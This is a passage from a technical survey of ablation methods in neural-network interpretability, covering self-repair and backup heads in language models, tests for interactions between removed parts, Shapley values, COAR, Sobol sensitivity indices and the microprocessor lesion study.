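Much of the compensation came from late blocks of neurons rather than from heads. These blocks normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, which McGrath and colleagues call *erasure*. Once the heads that supported the answer were gone, the blocks lowered its logit less. At layer 23, this accounted for almost all of the compensation. A later part can therefore compensate by starting to support the answer or by opposing it less. Head B in the opening example does both, since 1.5 points of its rise come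 from lost opposition and 0.5 points from new support.

It is unclear why training would protect a model against damage that never occurs in use. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break a part, which would favour networks that still work without that part, but they call this conjecture.

### Normalisation and a few neurons

Both of these studies used narrow tasks, and the Chinchilla study removed whole layers of heads. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads while the models processed ordinary text (a million tokens for Pythia-1B). They found that the remaining parts compensated for the removal of many late heads in several families of models.

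The compensation was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it was far smaller than the head's direct effect, and on others it was so much larger that removing the head improved the prediction. For one head in Pythia-410M with sizeable direct effects, those effects had no clear relation to the change in the logit.

Some of the compensation was for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. That model runs the heads and neurons of a layer side by side, so nothing comes after these heads except the final rescaling of the stream, or *normalisation*. This step divides the stream by a number S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so S falls to S′ and every remaining contribution grows. For a head in the last layer, the change in the right answer's logit is

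(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × direct effect of the removal

If the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.20 − 0.51, or −0.31. The rescaling offsets more than a third of the loss, even though no other part has taken over the head's function.

The replacement method affects how often S falls. Rushing and Nanda examined a head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. S fell on 91% of those tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They recommend either holding S fixed or avoiding zero ablation.

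They estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They had to cap each token's figure between 0 and 100% to get a usable average, and they treat the result as a rough indication. The 30% is a share of the direct effect, but their discussion also describes it as a share of the compensation, which would be a different quantity.

Another part of the compensation came from neurons that perform erasure. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron that depends on the head subtracts 0.7. Zeroing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

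A handful of neurons produced much of the compensation at any one time. The last block of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet when Rushing and Nanda removed a late head, a single neuron offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons responsible changed with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the compensation on more than 16% of the tokens.

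Rushing and Nanda also offer a speculative explanation, the *iterative inference hypothesis*, in which each layer improves the model's prediction of the next token and several heads can do the same job. If the first of these heads is missing, the signal that the job needs doing stays in the stream, and a later head responds to it. In support, they found that adding some heads' own output to their input made those heads contribute less, as if the output marked the job as done. However, heads that look up the previous token didn't seem to have any backups.

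They concluded that compensation probably has no single explanation. They are not very worried that it will interfere with finding circuits, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and will stand out even if compensation hides part of their effect. This argument is weaker when compensation is nearly complete, as it was for the name movers.

### Finding the backups by removing the main parts

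A backup that is idle in the intact model looks just like an irrelevant part. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, a paper from July 2026, prove that no score based only on a part's activity, its gradient and the effect of removing it from the intact model can always tell the two apart. Their method looks for parts that become important once the main ones are gone:

1. Choose the main components, such as the three name movers.
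2. Remove each remaining head from the intact model, one at a time, and measure how much the output changes.
3. Remove the main components together and record the new output.
4. With the main components still missing, remove each remaining head again, one at a time, and measure how much the output changes from step 3.
5. Subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 4, and rank the heads by this growth.

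They measure a change by squaring the shifts in the logits, with more weight on tokens to which the intact model assigns higher probability. These made-up figures show why the subtraction is useful.

| Head | Effect in intact model | Effect with main components gone | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Always important | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ranking by either of the first two measurements would put the second head on top, while ranking by growth puts the backup there.

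In tests on GPT-2 Small, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ranking heads by the growth in their direct contribution identified the known backups with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best of the standard attribution scores from the intact model. But two other measurements of the intact model did about as well: how closely a head's activity varied with that of the name movers (0.93), and its attention to the right name (0.96). Only four of the top eight heads in the growth ranking were known backups.

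Gong and colleagues tested whether removing any three heads that did as much damage would have exposed the same heads. They removed 16 other sets of three that disturbed the output about as much, and the average AUC fell to 0.40, worse than chance. When they held normalisation fixed, the AUC for the actual name movers rose to 0.983, so rescaling doesn't explain the result.

They also removed the name movers while freezing the top eight heads at their normal outputs, so that those heads could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when eight random heads were frozen instead. The heads the method found were therefore doing some of the compensating.

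Adding these eight heads to a circuit without backups cut its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. Incompleteness here covers only the removal of the name movers, and is the difference between how much the full model and the circuit each lose without them. Adding the known backups instead gave 0.30, and adding random heads gave 0.50.

A simpler ranking, which used step 4 without subtracting step 2, did better still, at 0.18. Gong and colleagues reply that the heads it picks match the known backups poorly. They removed each set of heads along with the name movers and compared the resulting logit difference with the one that remained after removing the known backups. The gap was 1.71 for the simpler ranking, 0.99 for theirs and 1.24 for random heads, so on this measure their method did modestly better than chance.

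In eight other models, the researchers studied *induction heads*, which help a model continue a repeated sequence by finding what came next the first time. They removed each model's four main induction heads and ten others. They chose the ten by growth, by the effect of removing each head alone, or by taking the model's next strongest induction heads. The table has a column for each method and gives the damage as a multiple of the damage from removing the main four and ten random heads.

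| Model | Growth | Single removal | Next induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.88 | 2.04 | 1.91 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.57 | 6.56 | 4.87 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.98 | 3.94 | 3.74 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 4.60 | 8.76 | 6.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.99 | 2.74 | 2.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.46 | 3.15 | 3.68 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.80 | 2.55 | 4.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.89 | 3.82 | 1.84 |

Ranking by growth beat random choice in every model, but it beat single removal in only five, and in one of those only slightly. With Qwen excluded, single removal did more damage on average than ranking by growth (4.3 against 3.8). The test also counts any damage as success, a measure that Gong and colleagues themselves reject in their GPT-2 experiments.

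A more direct check compared each head's growth with how much it restored after the main components were removed. The correlation was positive in 11 of 12 tests, but it averaged only 0.12. The method works on the circuit with known backups, but there is only weak evidence that it finds backups better than simpler methods do.

### Weakening a signal by degrees

These experiments all compare the intact model with one in which a part is entirely gone, so they can't show what happens in between. As head A's signal weakens, head B's contribution might stay at −1.5 and then suddenly jump, or it might rise steadily. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu tested this in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) by changing a signal in steps.

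They asked four models whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In each model, the researchers found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that accounted for 53–57% of the verdict. They then set the core to different values and expressed each value v as a *dose*:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's normal values on the two statements, and Δ is its value on the partner minus its value on the statement being judged. Suppose a neuron outputs 8 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner.

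| Neuron set to | Dose for the true statement | Dose for the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1 | −1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 | −1.67 | +1.67 |

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its normal value, 0 removes the difference between its values on true and false statements, and −1 gives it the value it has on the opposite statement. Zero ablation reverses the signal on the true statement and strengthens it on the false one, instead of removing it.

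Other replacement methods also produce doses that the researcher did not choose. Mean ablation gives a dose of about 0 on average, but the dose can be large when the neuron's two values are close together, reaching 5.1 in one case. If a researcher resamples from an equal mix of true and false statements, the dose is near +1 about half the time and near −1 the rest.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured the contribution E of later *directions*, which were single neurons or fixed mixtures of activity. With the core held at a given dose, they replaced a direction's activity with its activity on the partner statement and recorded how much of the model's preference for the right verdict disappeared. They found that the contribution approximately followed a straight line:

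E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant, own, is what the direction contributes when the core carries no signal. The slope, γ, measures how that contribution changes with the core's signal. The researchers call the direction a *relay* if γ is positive, meaning its contribution falls as the signal weakens, and a *counterweight* if γ is negative, meaning its contribution rises.

If removing head A amounts to a dose of 0, head B would have an own value of 0.5 and a slope of −2.0. Head B would then be at −1.5 at the normal dose of +1 and at 0.5 at a dose of 0. At a dose of ½, the law predicts −0.5, but a head that switches on only when the signal is almost gone would still be at −1.5.

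The researchers tested 81 directions that come after the core and write words related to truth or falsity. They fitted each line to doses of +1, 0 and −1, then checked its predictions at +½ and −½. The last column gives the share of the variation at those two doses that the lines explained.

| Model | Directions tested | Reliable slope | Counterweights | Relays | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
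| Llama-3-8B | 20 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 91% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | 17 | 14 | 3 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 23 | 19 | 11 | 8 | 65% |
| All | 81 | 68 | 52 | 16 | – |

The 68 directions count as following the law because their slopes are reliably different from zero, which is a weaker standard than lying on a straight line. The two test doses also fall between doses used for the fit. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that joining the nearest measured points predicted the results better, with about a quarter of the squared error. Beyond a dose of −1, most of the lines fail because the response levels off.

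The average response is gradual, which counts against a single switch that flips at the same dose every time. There could still be switches, because if a direction switched on at a different dose for each statement, the average response over hundreds of statements would also rise gradually.

From these results, Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensation occurs because some parts already oppose the right verdict in the intact model, and they oppose it less as the core's signal weakens. For example, according to its fitted line, one neuron in layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B lowers the preference for the right verdict by 2.9 in the intact model, by 1.8 at a dose of 0 and by 0.6 at a dose of −1.

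In the three neurons they checked, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change. This is consistent with the earlier estimate of 30%, because deleting a head tends to shorten the residual stream, while swapping one value for another doesn't necessarily do so.

The main experiments cover one task and one answer position, the token at which the model gives its verdict. The choice of directions also limits what the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays can show about networks in general. The researchers say they can't rule out parts that are unconnected to the core's signal in the intact model and become active only after a removal.

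The researchers ran a smaller test on GPT-2 Small's indirect-object circuit, where they changed the dose of two name movers and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven of the ten had a reliable slope, all negative. A negative name mover had the steepest, at −0.89, followed by a backup head at −0.13. They conclude that the backup behavior reported in 2022 was also the release of something already active.

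A negative slope shows only that a head contributes more when the signal weakens, not that the backup heads had been opposing the right answer. One of the seven heads, the third name mover, supports the right name in the intact model and supports it more when the other two name movers weaken. Calling it a counterweight is consistent with the definition but misleading about what it does.

### When removing a part seems to do nothing

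Suppose a head adds 3 to the gap between the right and wrong answers, but removing it leaves the gap unchanged. A later part might be a reactive backup, which contributes 0 normally and 3 after the removal. Or it might be in standing opposition, contributing −3 normally and 0 after the removal. The table shows how the gap would change in four tests.

| Test | Reactive backup | Standing opposition |
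|---|---|---|
| Remove the head | 0 | 0 |
| Remove the later part | 0 | +3 |
| Remove both | −3 | 0 |
| Remove the head and freeze the later part | −3 | −3 |

With a reactive backup, the intact model gets those 3 points from the head, so it would be wrong to conclude that the model doesn't rely on the head. With standing opposition, the head is active but the later part cancels its contribution, so the pair has no net effect on this answer. The head could still matter a great deal on an input where the later part didn't respond to it.

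Freezing the later part shows that it compensates, but the result is the same under both interpretations. To distinguish between them, a researcher has to remove the later part from the intact model or remove both parts together. If the head's direct effect is also near zero, the head is more likely to be unimportant, but it could still supply information to later parts and have a backup that supplies the same information when the head is removed.

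In GPT-2 Small, removing the name movers alone lowered the logit difference by 0.28, removing the eight known backups alone lowered it by 0.30, and removing all eleven heads lowered it by 1.30. This fits the backup reading, except that the backups are already partly active in the intact model, where as a group they support the right answer. The negative name mover with the steep slope fits the other reading, so the same circuit appears to compensate in both ways.

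## Removing several parts at once

Testing one part at a time can mislead even if nothing compensates for the missing part. Suppose parts A and B each output 1, and a later neuron adds them and outputs yes if the sum reaches its threshold. Either part is enough for a yes if the threshold is 1, but both are necessary if it is 2.

Let c be the cost of a removal, meaning how far the output falls when a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. The *interaction* between A and B is the cost of removing them together minus their separate costs:

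μ(A,B) = c(A,B) − c(A) − c(B)

| Structure | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Each supplies half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

If either part is enough, neither appears to matter when they are removed one at a time. If both are needed, their separate effects add up to twice the effect of removing both. The separate effects add up to the correct total only in the last row, where each part adds half of the output. Backup heads also produce a positive interaction. For GPT-2 Small's name movers and their known backups, the interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30, or 0.72.

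Testing every pair may not be enough either. If any one of three parts can do the job alone, removing one or two of them has no effect, and only removing all three does. A complete account needs an interaction term for every set of parts, and the number of sets doubles with each added part. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ sets.

### Sharing out the credit

The averaging that SHAP applies to input features also works for parts. A part's *Shapley value* is the drop from removing it, averaged over every order in which the parts can be removed.

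If either part is enough on its own, the first removal causes a drop of 0 and the second causes a drop of 1. Each part goes first in one of the two orders, so each part's average drop is (0 + 1)/2, or 0.5. If both parts are needed, the first removal causes a drop of 1 and the second causes a drop of 0, so the average is again 0.5. The parts that supply half each also have an average of 0.5.

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) lists the rules that only this division satisfies. The values must add up to the total, a part that never changes anything gets zero, interchangeable parts get equal values, and if two output measures are added together, each part's values for them are added too. In each row of the table, A and B are interchangeable and the total is 1, so each gets 0.5. Shapley values divide the credit fairly, but they can't show whether the model would still work without A.

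### Every combination of layers

A researcher can test every combination if the parts are few and large. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (October 2026), Su, Xiang and colleagues divided the layers of four language models into pairs of neighbours. They removed every combination of up to six pairs, or up to four in the largest model. In the smallest model, they also removed every combination of up to three single layers. They tested about 53,000 combinations in all, and measured how much each one raised the model's loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, on 16 short passages from Wikipedia.

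They called a group critical if removing it alone more than doubled perplexity. The last two columns show how much higher perplexity was after removing the best block of consecutive layers than after removing the best set of the same size.

| Model | Groups | Critical groups | Four groups removed | Six groups removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14 | 4 | 28% | 588% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 17 | 5 | 252% | 447% |
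| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 3 | 34% | 190% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 3 | 18% | – |

The critical groups were usually the first ones, as expected from the single-layer tests. Interactions between them were large and negative, because once removing one group has ruined the model, removing another can't make it much worse. A negative interaction is therefore weak evidence that two layers work together, because two critical layers with unrelated functions would also produce one.

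Among the other groups, removing two nearby groups damaged the model more than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. This extra damage shrank with distance, to about 37% of its size every 2.9 layers in Gemma and every 6.4 layers in Llama, and was close to zero beyond about ten layers. An unbroken block is therefore a poor choice for removal. When four or more groups were removed, the best set always consisted of two or three separate runs of layers.

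Interactions also mattered more as more layers were removed. In Qwen3-1.7B, the damage from removing two groups together differed from the sum of their individual damages by an average of 21% of the joint damage. For six groups, the average difference was 50%. In Llama, it rose from 7% to 25%.

Choosing layers by testing each removal separately can therefore lead to removing the wrong ones. When Su and colleagues removed the four groups whose individual removal did the least damage, perplexity was 33% above the best possible in Qwen3-1.7B and 581% above it in Gemma. The least damaging groups tend to be neighbours, so removing them together causes the extra damage. A greedy search, which removes the least damaging group and then retests all the others in the reduced model, found the best set in 13 of 20 cases.

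Adding pairwise interactions to the damage from single removals can lead to a worse choice of parts to remove. Suppose there are three critical groups, and removing one, two or all three does 5 units of damage. Each pair then has an interaction of −5. The single damages add up to 15 and the pairwise interactions to −15, so the calculation predicts no damage from removing all three. The sets that looked best on this kind of calculation were between 189 and 226,000 times worse than the actual best.

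### Why neighbouring layers cost more together

An interaction can come from the output measure alone. In the earlier example with "Mary" and "John", each removal lowers the logit difference by 2, from 4 to 2 and then to 0, so there is no interaction in the logits. The loss, however, rises from 0.02 to 0.13 and then to 0.69. One removal raises it by 0.11 and two raise it by 0.67, an interaction of about 0.46.

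Su and colleagues tested whether the curvature of the loss could explain their result. If it did, removing the parts together should change the logits by the sum of the separate changes, but the joint change differed from that sum by 50–70%. The curvature also contributed to the calculated interaction between distant groups, where the actual interaction was zero. Most of the effect must therefore arise inside the network.

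They tested three other explanations:

- **Unusual input to later layers.** They replaced each removed group's contribution with its average instead of deleting it. Neighbouring groups still interacted.
- **Compensation.** If later layers can restore what one group contributed but not what two did, the amount they restore should predict the interaction. The correlation was only 0.17, compared with 0.72 for how close together the groups were.
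- **Similar functions.** If neighbouring layers do similar work, losing one is cheap as long as the other remains. After allowing for distance, similarity between two groups' contributions predicted their interaction in Qwen3-1.7B and Llama (correlations of 0.37 and 0.36), but only weakly in Qwen3-14B (0.11) and not at all in Gemma (−0.06).

The researchers conclude that the interaction comes from the lost computation. The test with averages rules out a missing constant as the cause, but not every kind of abnormal state, since averages can be unnatural too. The compensation test is strong evidence against compensation as the main cause, though with a correlation of 0.17 it could still contribute a little. Similar functions remain a partial explanation in two of the four models, so nobody yet knows why the effect appears in all of them.

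### Filling the gap with a linear repair

People who remove layers to make a model faster often try to repair the damage. In a method called ReplaceMe, the repair is a matrix T, which multiplies the output m of the last neuron block before the gap. Let y be the rest of the stream at that point, and h the stream that the intact model would have after the missing layers. The researcher chooses T to minimise the average of

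‖y + mT − h‖²

plus a small penalty on large entries in T. One matrix covers a whole run of missing layers.

The next table gives perplexity after Su and colleagues removed six groups, or four from Qwen3-14B.

| Model | Intact | Best set without repair | Same set, repaired | Best set for repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.5 | 229.2 | 80.2 | 76.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 32.0 | 93.5 | 64.1 | 51.9 |
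| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.7 | 84.2 | 44.1 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.0 | 23.1 | 25.6 | 19.1 |

With repair, the best set to remove was one or two runs of adjacent layers. A single matrix fitted to a whole run accounts for the interactions inside it, so removing neighbours together does less extra damage than it does without repair. Scattered gaps need several matrices, each fitted as if the rest of the network were intact. In Qwen3-14B, repairing the scattered set made the model worse. Layers chosen for removal with repair are also a bad choice without it. In a greedy search over single layers, taking the repair away raised perplexity about fourfold on average.

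So which layers matter least depends on what will fill the gap, just as the importance of a head depends on what replaces its output. It also depends on the test. When Su and colleagues removed eight of Llama's 32 layers, chosen by their effect on Wikipedia text, and repaired the gaps, perplexity was 22.6, but accuracy on the MMLU exam questions fell from 68.4% to 27.0%, close to guessing. Removing eight late layers chosen by Block Influence gave a worse perplexity, 39.4, but accuracy fell only to 67.1%.

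### Neuron Shapley

Nobody can test every combination of thousands of small parts, so researchers test a sample. Ghorbani and Zou estimated Shapley values for the 17,216 filters in Inception-v3, an image classifier. (A filter is the set of weights behind one unit.) They removed the filters one by one in a random order, fixing each filter's output at its average, and recorded how much accuracy dropped after each removal. They then repeated this with new orders and averaged the drops for each filter.

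Two shortcuts made the computation practical. The first was to stop each run once accuracy fell below 20%, since further removals could lower it only slightly. The second was to concentrate the sampling on filters whose place in the top 100 was still uncertain. In tests on a smaller network, this cut the number of samples by about a factor of eleven.

Removing the ten filters with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. Calculating the values took 21 hours on 100 machines. Ghorbani and Zou report about 45 million forward passes, each on a batch of 128 images. But they also report using 3,000 removal orders with mostly fewer than 1,500 removals each, which would give at most 4.5 million passes.

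Removing about a tenth of the filters at random is enough to break Inception-v3. So in any one removal order, roughly nine filters in ten are removed after the network has stopped working, and they score zero. A filter's value comes almost entirely from networks that still have more than 90% of their filters. This makes the result more relevant to the intact model than the formula suggests, since the formula weights every level of damage equally.

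Researchers can use the same method to look for the source of a difference between groups, which they couldn't do with the threshold tests of face recognition. Ghorbani and Zou took a network that classifies faces by gender and removed the filters that most reduced its accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of Black and white women and men. Accuracy on Black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%, and average accuracy rose from 84.9% to 91.7%.

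A gain of 27.2 points in one of four equal groups raises the average by 6.8 points, which accounts for the whole increase. But accuracy on white women also improved substantially, so accuracy on men must have fallen. The removal may have made the network more likely to answer "woman" in general, which changing the decision threshold could also have done. To find out whether these filters process Black women's faces differently, a researcher would have to compare the removal with a threshold change that produces the same number of "woman" answers.

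### Predicting joint removals with COAR

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, use many joint removals to predict new ones. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), explains a model's output on one example at a time:

1. Choose the components, a way of disabling them and an output measure. The researchers usually set weights to zero and measured how far the correct class's logit was above the highest other logit.
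2. Disable a random 5% or 10% of the components together and record the output.
3. Repeat this tens of thousands of times with new random sets.
4. Fit a linear model, in which the predicted output is a constant b plus a number wᵢ for each component i that is still present.
5. Disable new random sets and compare the predictions with the actual outputs.

Each wᵢ estimates how much the output falls when component i is removed. The table compares the accuracy of predictions based on these estimates with that of predictions made by adding up the effects of removing each component on its own. The last two columns show average correlations between predicted and actual outputs.

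| Model | Components | Share disabled | COAR | Single removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 10% | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 15% | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 5% | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 10% | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82,944 | 5% | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82,944 | 10% | 0.58 | 0.39 |

All three models classify images, but COAR also worked on language models. With 2.5% of the components disabled, the correlation was 0.85 for GPT-2 on children's stories and 0.66 for Phi-2 on yes-or-no questions.

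COAR is clearly better than adding up single removals, but a correlation of 0.65 means its predictions account for only about 42% of the variation in the output. Much of the rest probably comes from interactions between parts, because a linear model has no terms for them. Some of it must also come from errors in estimating so many numbers.

The main drawback is the number of forward passes, which was 50,000 for each example in ResNet-18, 100,000 in ResNet-50 and 200,000 in ViT-B/16. Removing components one at a time takes one pass per component, or 22,720 for ResNet-50, but COAR beat single removals on that model with 20,000 passes. Disabling 5% of ResNet-50 tests 1,136 filters at once, so each pass provides some information about all of them.

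The weights depend on the share of components that the researcher disables. If each part is missing independently with probability p, the best linear fit to the opening examples gives A a weight of p when either part is enough and 1 − p when both are needed. With half the parts missing, both weights are 0.5, the same as the Shapley values. With 5% missing, they are 0.05 and 0.95, close to the 0 and 1 from single removals. Disabling a small share therefore distinguishes the two structures, but it gives almost no weight to a part that has a substitute. Shah and colleagues found that COAR predicts best when the new sets of disabled components are about the same size as those used for the fit.

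Random sets are an easy test in one respect, since they rarely contain all the parts that matter for a particular behaviour. The researchers also used the weights to pick eight filters in ResNet-50 that should matter for recognising chain-link fences but not for other classes. Removing them lowered accuracy on that class from 66% to 20% and left overall accuracy about the same. This is good evidence that the weights can also predict the effects of targeted removals, at least small ones.

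### What statisticians object to in one-at-a-time tests

Engineers and scientists had the same problem with simulations long before anyone removed parts from a neural network. *Sensitivity analysis* studies how uncertainty in a model's inputs contributes to uncertainty in its output. A common approach changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their standard values.

Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, object that changing one input at a time explores very little of the space of possible inputs. Suppose each of three inputs can range from 0 to 1, so that the possible combinations fill a cube. Changing one input at a time from the centre reaches the middle of each face but never a corner, and all the tested points lie within a sphere that just touches the faces. This sphere fills about half of the cube, but with ten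 inputs the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the space. Saltelli and colleagues consider the approach perfunctory unless the model is known to be linear, and recommend methods that change several inputs together.

The objection also applies to removing components, but with less force. Removing the parts of a ten-part network one at a time tests only 11 of the 1,024 possible combinations, counting the intact network. In a simulation, any combination of uncertain inputs might be the true one, whereas a network normally runs with all its parts. Most of the untested combinations are therefore broken networks, from which we learn little about the intact one. However, single removals can miss the few combinations that would show that one part can substitute for another or that several parts perform a function together.

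### Sobol indices

A standard way to account for combinations is to vary all the inputs at random and divide up the variance of the output. According to *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (2024), Sobol proposed the basic index in 1993, and Homma and Saltelli added the total index in 1996. For an output f and an input xᵢ:

- First-order index = Var(E[f | xᵢ]) / Var(f)
- Total index = E[Var(f | all other inputs)] / Var(f)

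The first-order index is the share of the variance that xᵢ explains by itself. The total index adds every interaction that involves xᵢ. It equals the share of the variance that remains, on average, when all the other inputs are known.

Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, calculated these indices for a ten-parameter model of how strongly a material resists deformation. One parameter explained about 70% of the variance by itself, and its interaction with another explained a further 6%. They calculated the indices directly from two million runs of the model, and got matching results by fitting a fast approximation to 1,000 runs and analysing that instead. COAR uses the same idea, with a linear approximation.

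For the opening examples, suppose each part is present half the time, independently of the other.

| Structure | First-order index of A | Total index of A |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Both are needed | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Each supplies half | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The gap between the two indices shows that A interacts with B in the first two cases but not in the third. It doesn't show which kind of interaction, because variances are based on squares, which lose the sign. A researcher who wants to know whether B can substitute for A still has to remove both and calculate μ.

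### When parts don't vary independently

The division of variance assumes that the inputs vary independently. *Local Polynomial Estimation for Sensitivity Analysis on Models With Correlated Inputs* (2008) warns that the results can be "highly misleading" when this assumption is false. The components of a network usually don't vary independently, because they all respond to the same input and later ones calculate their outputs from those of earlier ones.

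Suppose two neurons always have the same output and a later part adds their outputs. We can calculate the sum exactly from either output, so each neuron has a first-order index of 1. But once we know one output, learning the other gives us no more information, so each neuron has a total index of 0. The total index is therefore smaller than the first-order index, even though it is meant to include everything in it.

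Researchers can restore independence by setting the values themselves. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) does this for inputs by masking regions of an image. *CRAFT* (2022) does it inside a network by describing a layer's activity as a mixture of concepts and randomly changing the amount of each. The calculation is then valid, but many of the mixtures may never arise from a real picture, so the Sobol indices partly describe how the network responds to abnormal states.

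The alternative is to keep the natural variation and use a version of Shapley values based on variance. Francom and Nachtsheim recommend these for dependent inputs because the values still add up to the total variance and divide the effects of correlated inputs fairly. This fair division can be a drawback when explaining a network. Suppose the output depends only on neuron A, and neuron B always has the same value as A but connects to nothing. B predicts the output as well as A does, so each gets half the credit. Removing B would not change the output, so a Shapley value based on removals, like Ghorbani and Zou's, would correctly give B zero.

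## Tests of whether measured effects show what a model relies on

In the last example, recording the activity of neurons A and B could never show which of them the output depends on, but removing them one at a time could. This is the strongest argument for perturbation. A component's activity can rise and fall with an output because both respond to the same input. But if a researcher changes only the component and the output then changes, the component must have affected the output.

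Kadem and Zheng apply this argument to a dispute about attention. In 2019 Serrano and Smith questioned whether the patterns that attention heads produce drive a model's behaviour. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that a pattern can matter even if a different one would have given the same output. Removing heads shows whether they matter, which can't be determined by looking at the patterns. Kadem and Zheng call head ablation the strongest available method for establishing causes in neural networks.

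In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos grade hypotheses about neurons that respond to one feature. They call a hypothesis weak if it predicts only that such neurons exist. A prediction that removing them will lower accuracy is better, because it is a causal claim, but they still rate it "average". A strong hypothesis also predicts the pattern of the damage. For example, it might predict that removing neurons that respond to curves will harm accuracy on round objects, and that removing the most selective of them will do the most harm.

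A drop in accuracy by itself is consistent with many explanations. To find out how often researchers pick the right one, we need systems whose workings are already known.

### Breaking a chip one transistor at a time

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of brain research to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. Engineers understand this chip completely. Jonas and Kording disabled each of the 3,510 transistors in a simulation of the chip, one at a time, and checked whether it could still start the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

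Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the other 385 stopped one or two games. Some of these transistors stopped only Donkey Kong when disabled, so they were necessary for that game and perfectly specific to it when the other two games were used as controls.

Jonas and Kording call the idea of a Donkey Kong transistor "grossly misleading". The transistors form simple circuits, such as ones that add two binary digits, and any program can use them. Removing a transistor might stop only one of the three games because only that game uses a certain operation while starting. A fourth game that used the operation would fail too.

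The measurements were correct, but they revealed very little about how the chip works. The chip repeatedly reads an instruction, decodes it and carries it out, and a list of 3,510 broken or working games doesn't describe that process. Jonas and Kording think the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had performed a single operation over and over. Recording the transistors' activity was no more informative. Some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen but had no direct role in setting it.

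In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison with the brain "provocative, but misleading". Brains respond variably, change as they learn and have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones. A chip runs programs that are separate from it, whereas in the brain "the software is the hardware". Another neuroscientist, Anthony Zador, was more sympathetic and agreed that current methods might never reveal how the brain computes. Jonas and Kording accept many of these differences but argue that they should make the chip easier to understand, because it is deterministic, has only one type of transistor and allows any experiment.

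Researchers can measure and change every number inside an artificial network exactly, as *Causal Abstraction* points out, so they can't blame poor instruments for a misleading result, just as they couldn't with the chip. However, Sejnowski's point about software applies to networks as well as brains. No transistor could be specialised for Donkey Kong, because the game isn't part of the chip. But a network's weights contain everything it has learned, so its parts can be specialised, as the unit that responds to beds seems to be. The chip study is therefore weak evidence against specialised parts in networks, but good evidence that a part with a general function can look specialised when it is tested against only two control tasks.

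Later papers proposed goals meant to improve on a list of lesions. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) defines the goal as a faithful summary much shorter than the system itself, which rules out storing a complete simulation. *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022) aims only to identify which of the chip's transistors affect which others. This is hard to determine from recordings alone, so it uses single perturbations, which work well for this narrower question. In one short period, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs had a causal link.

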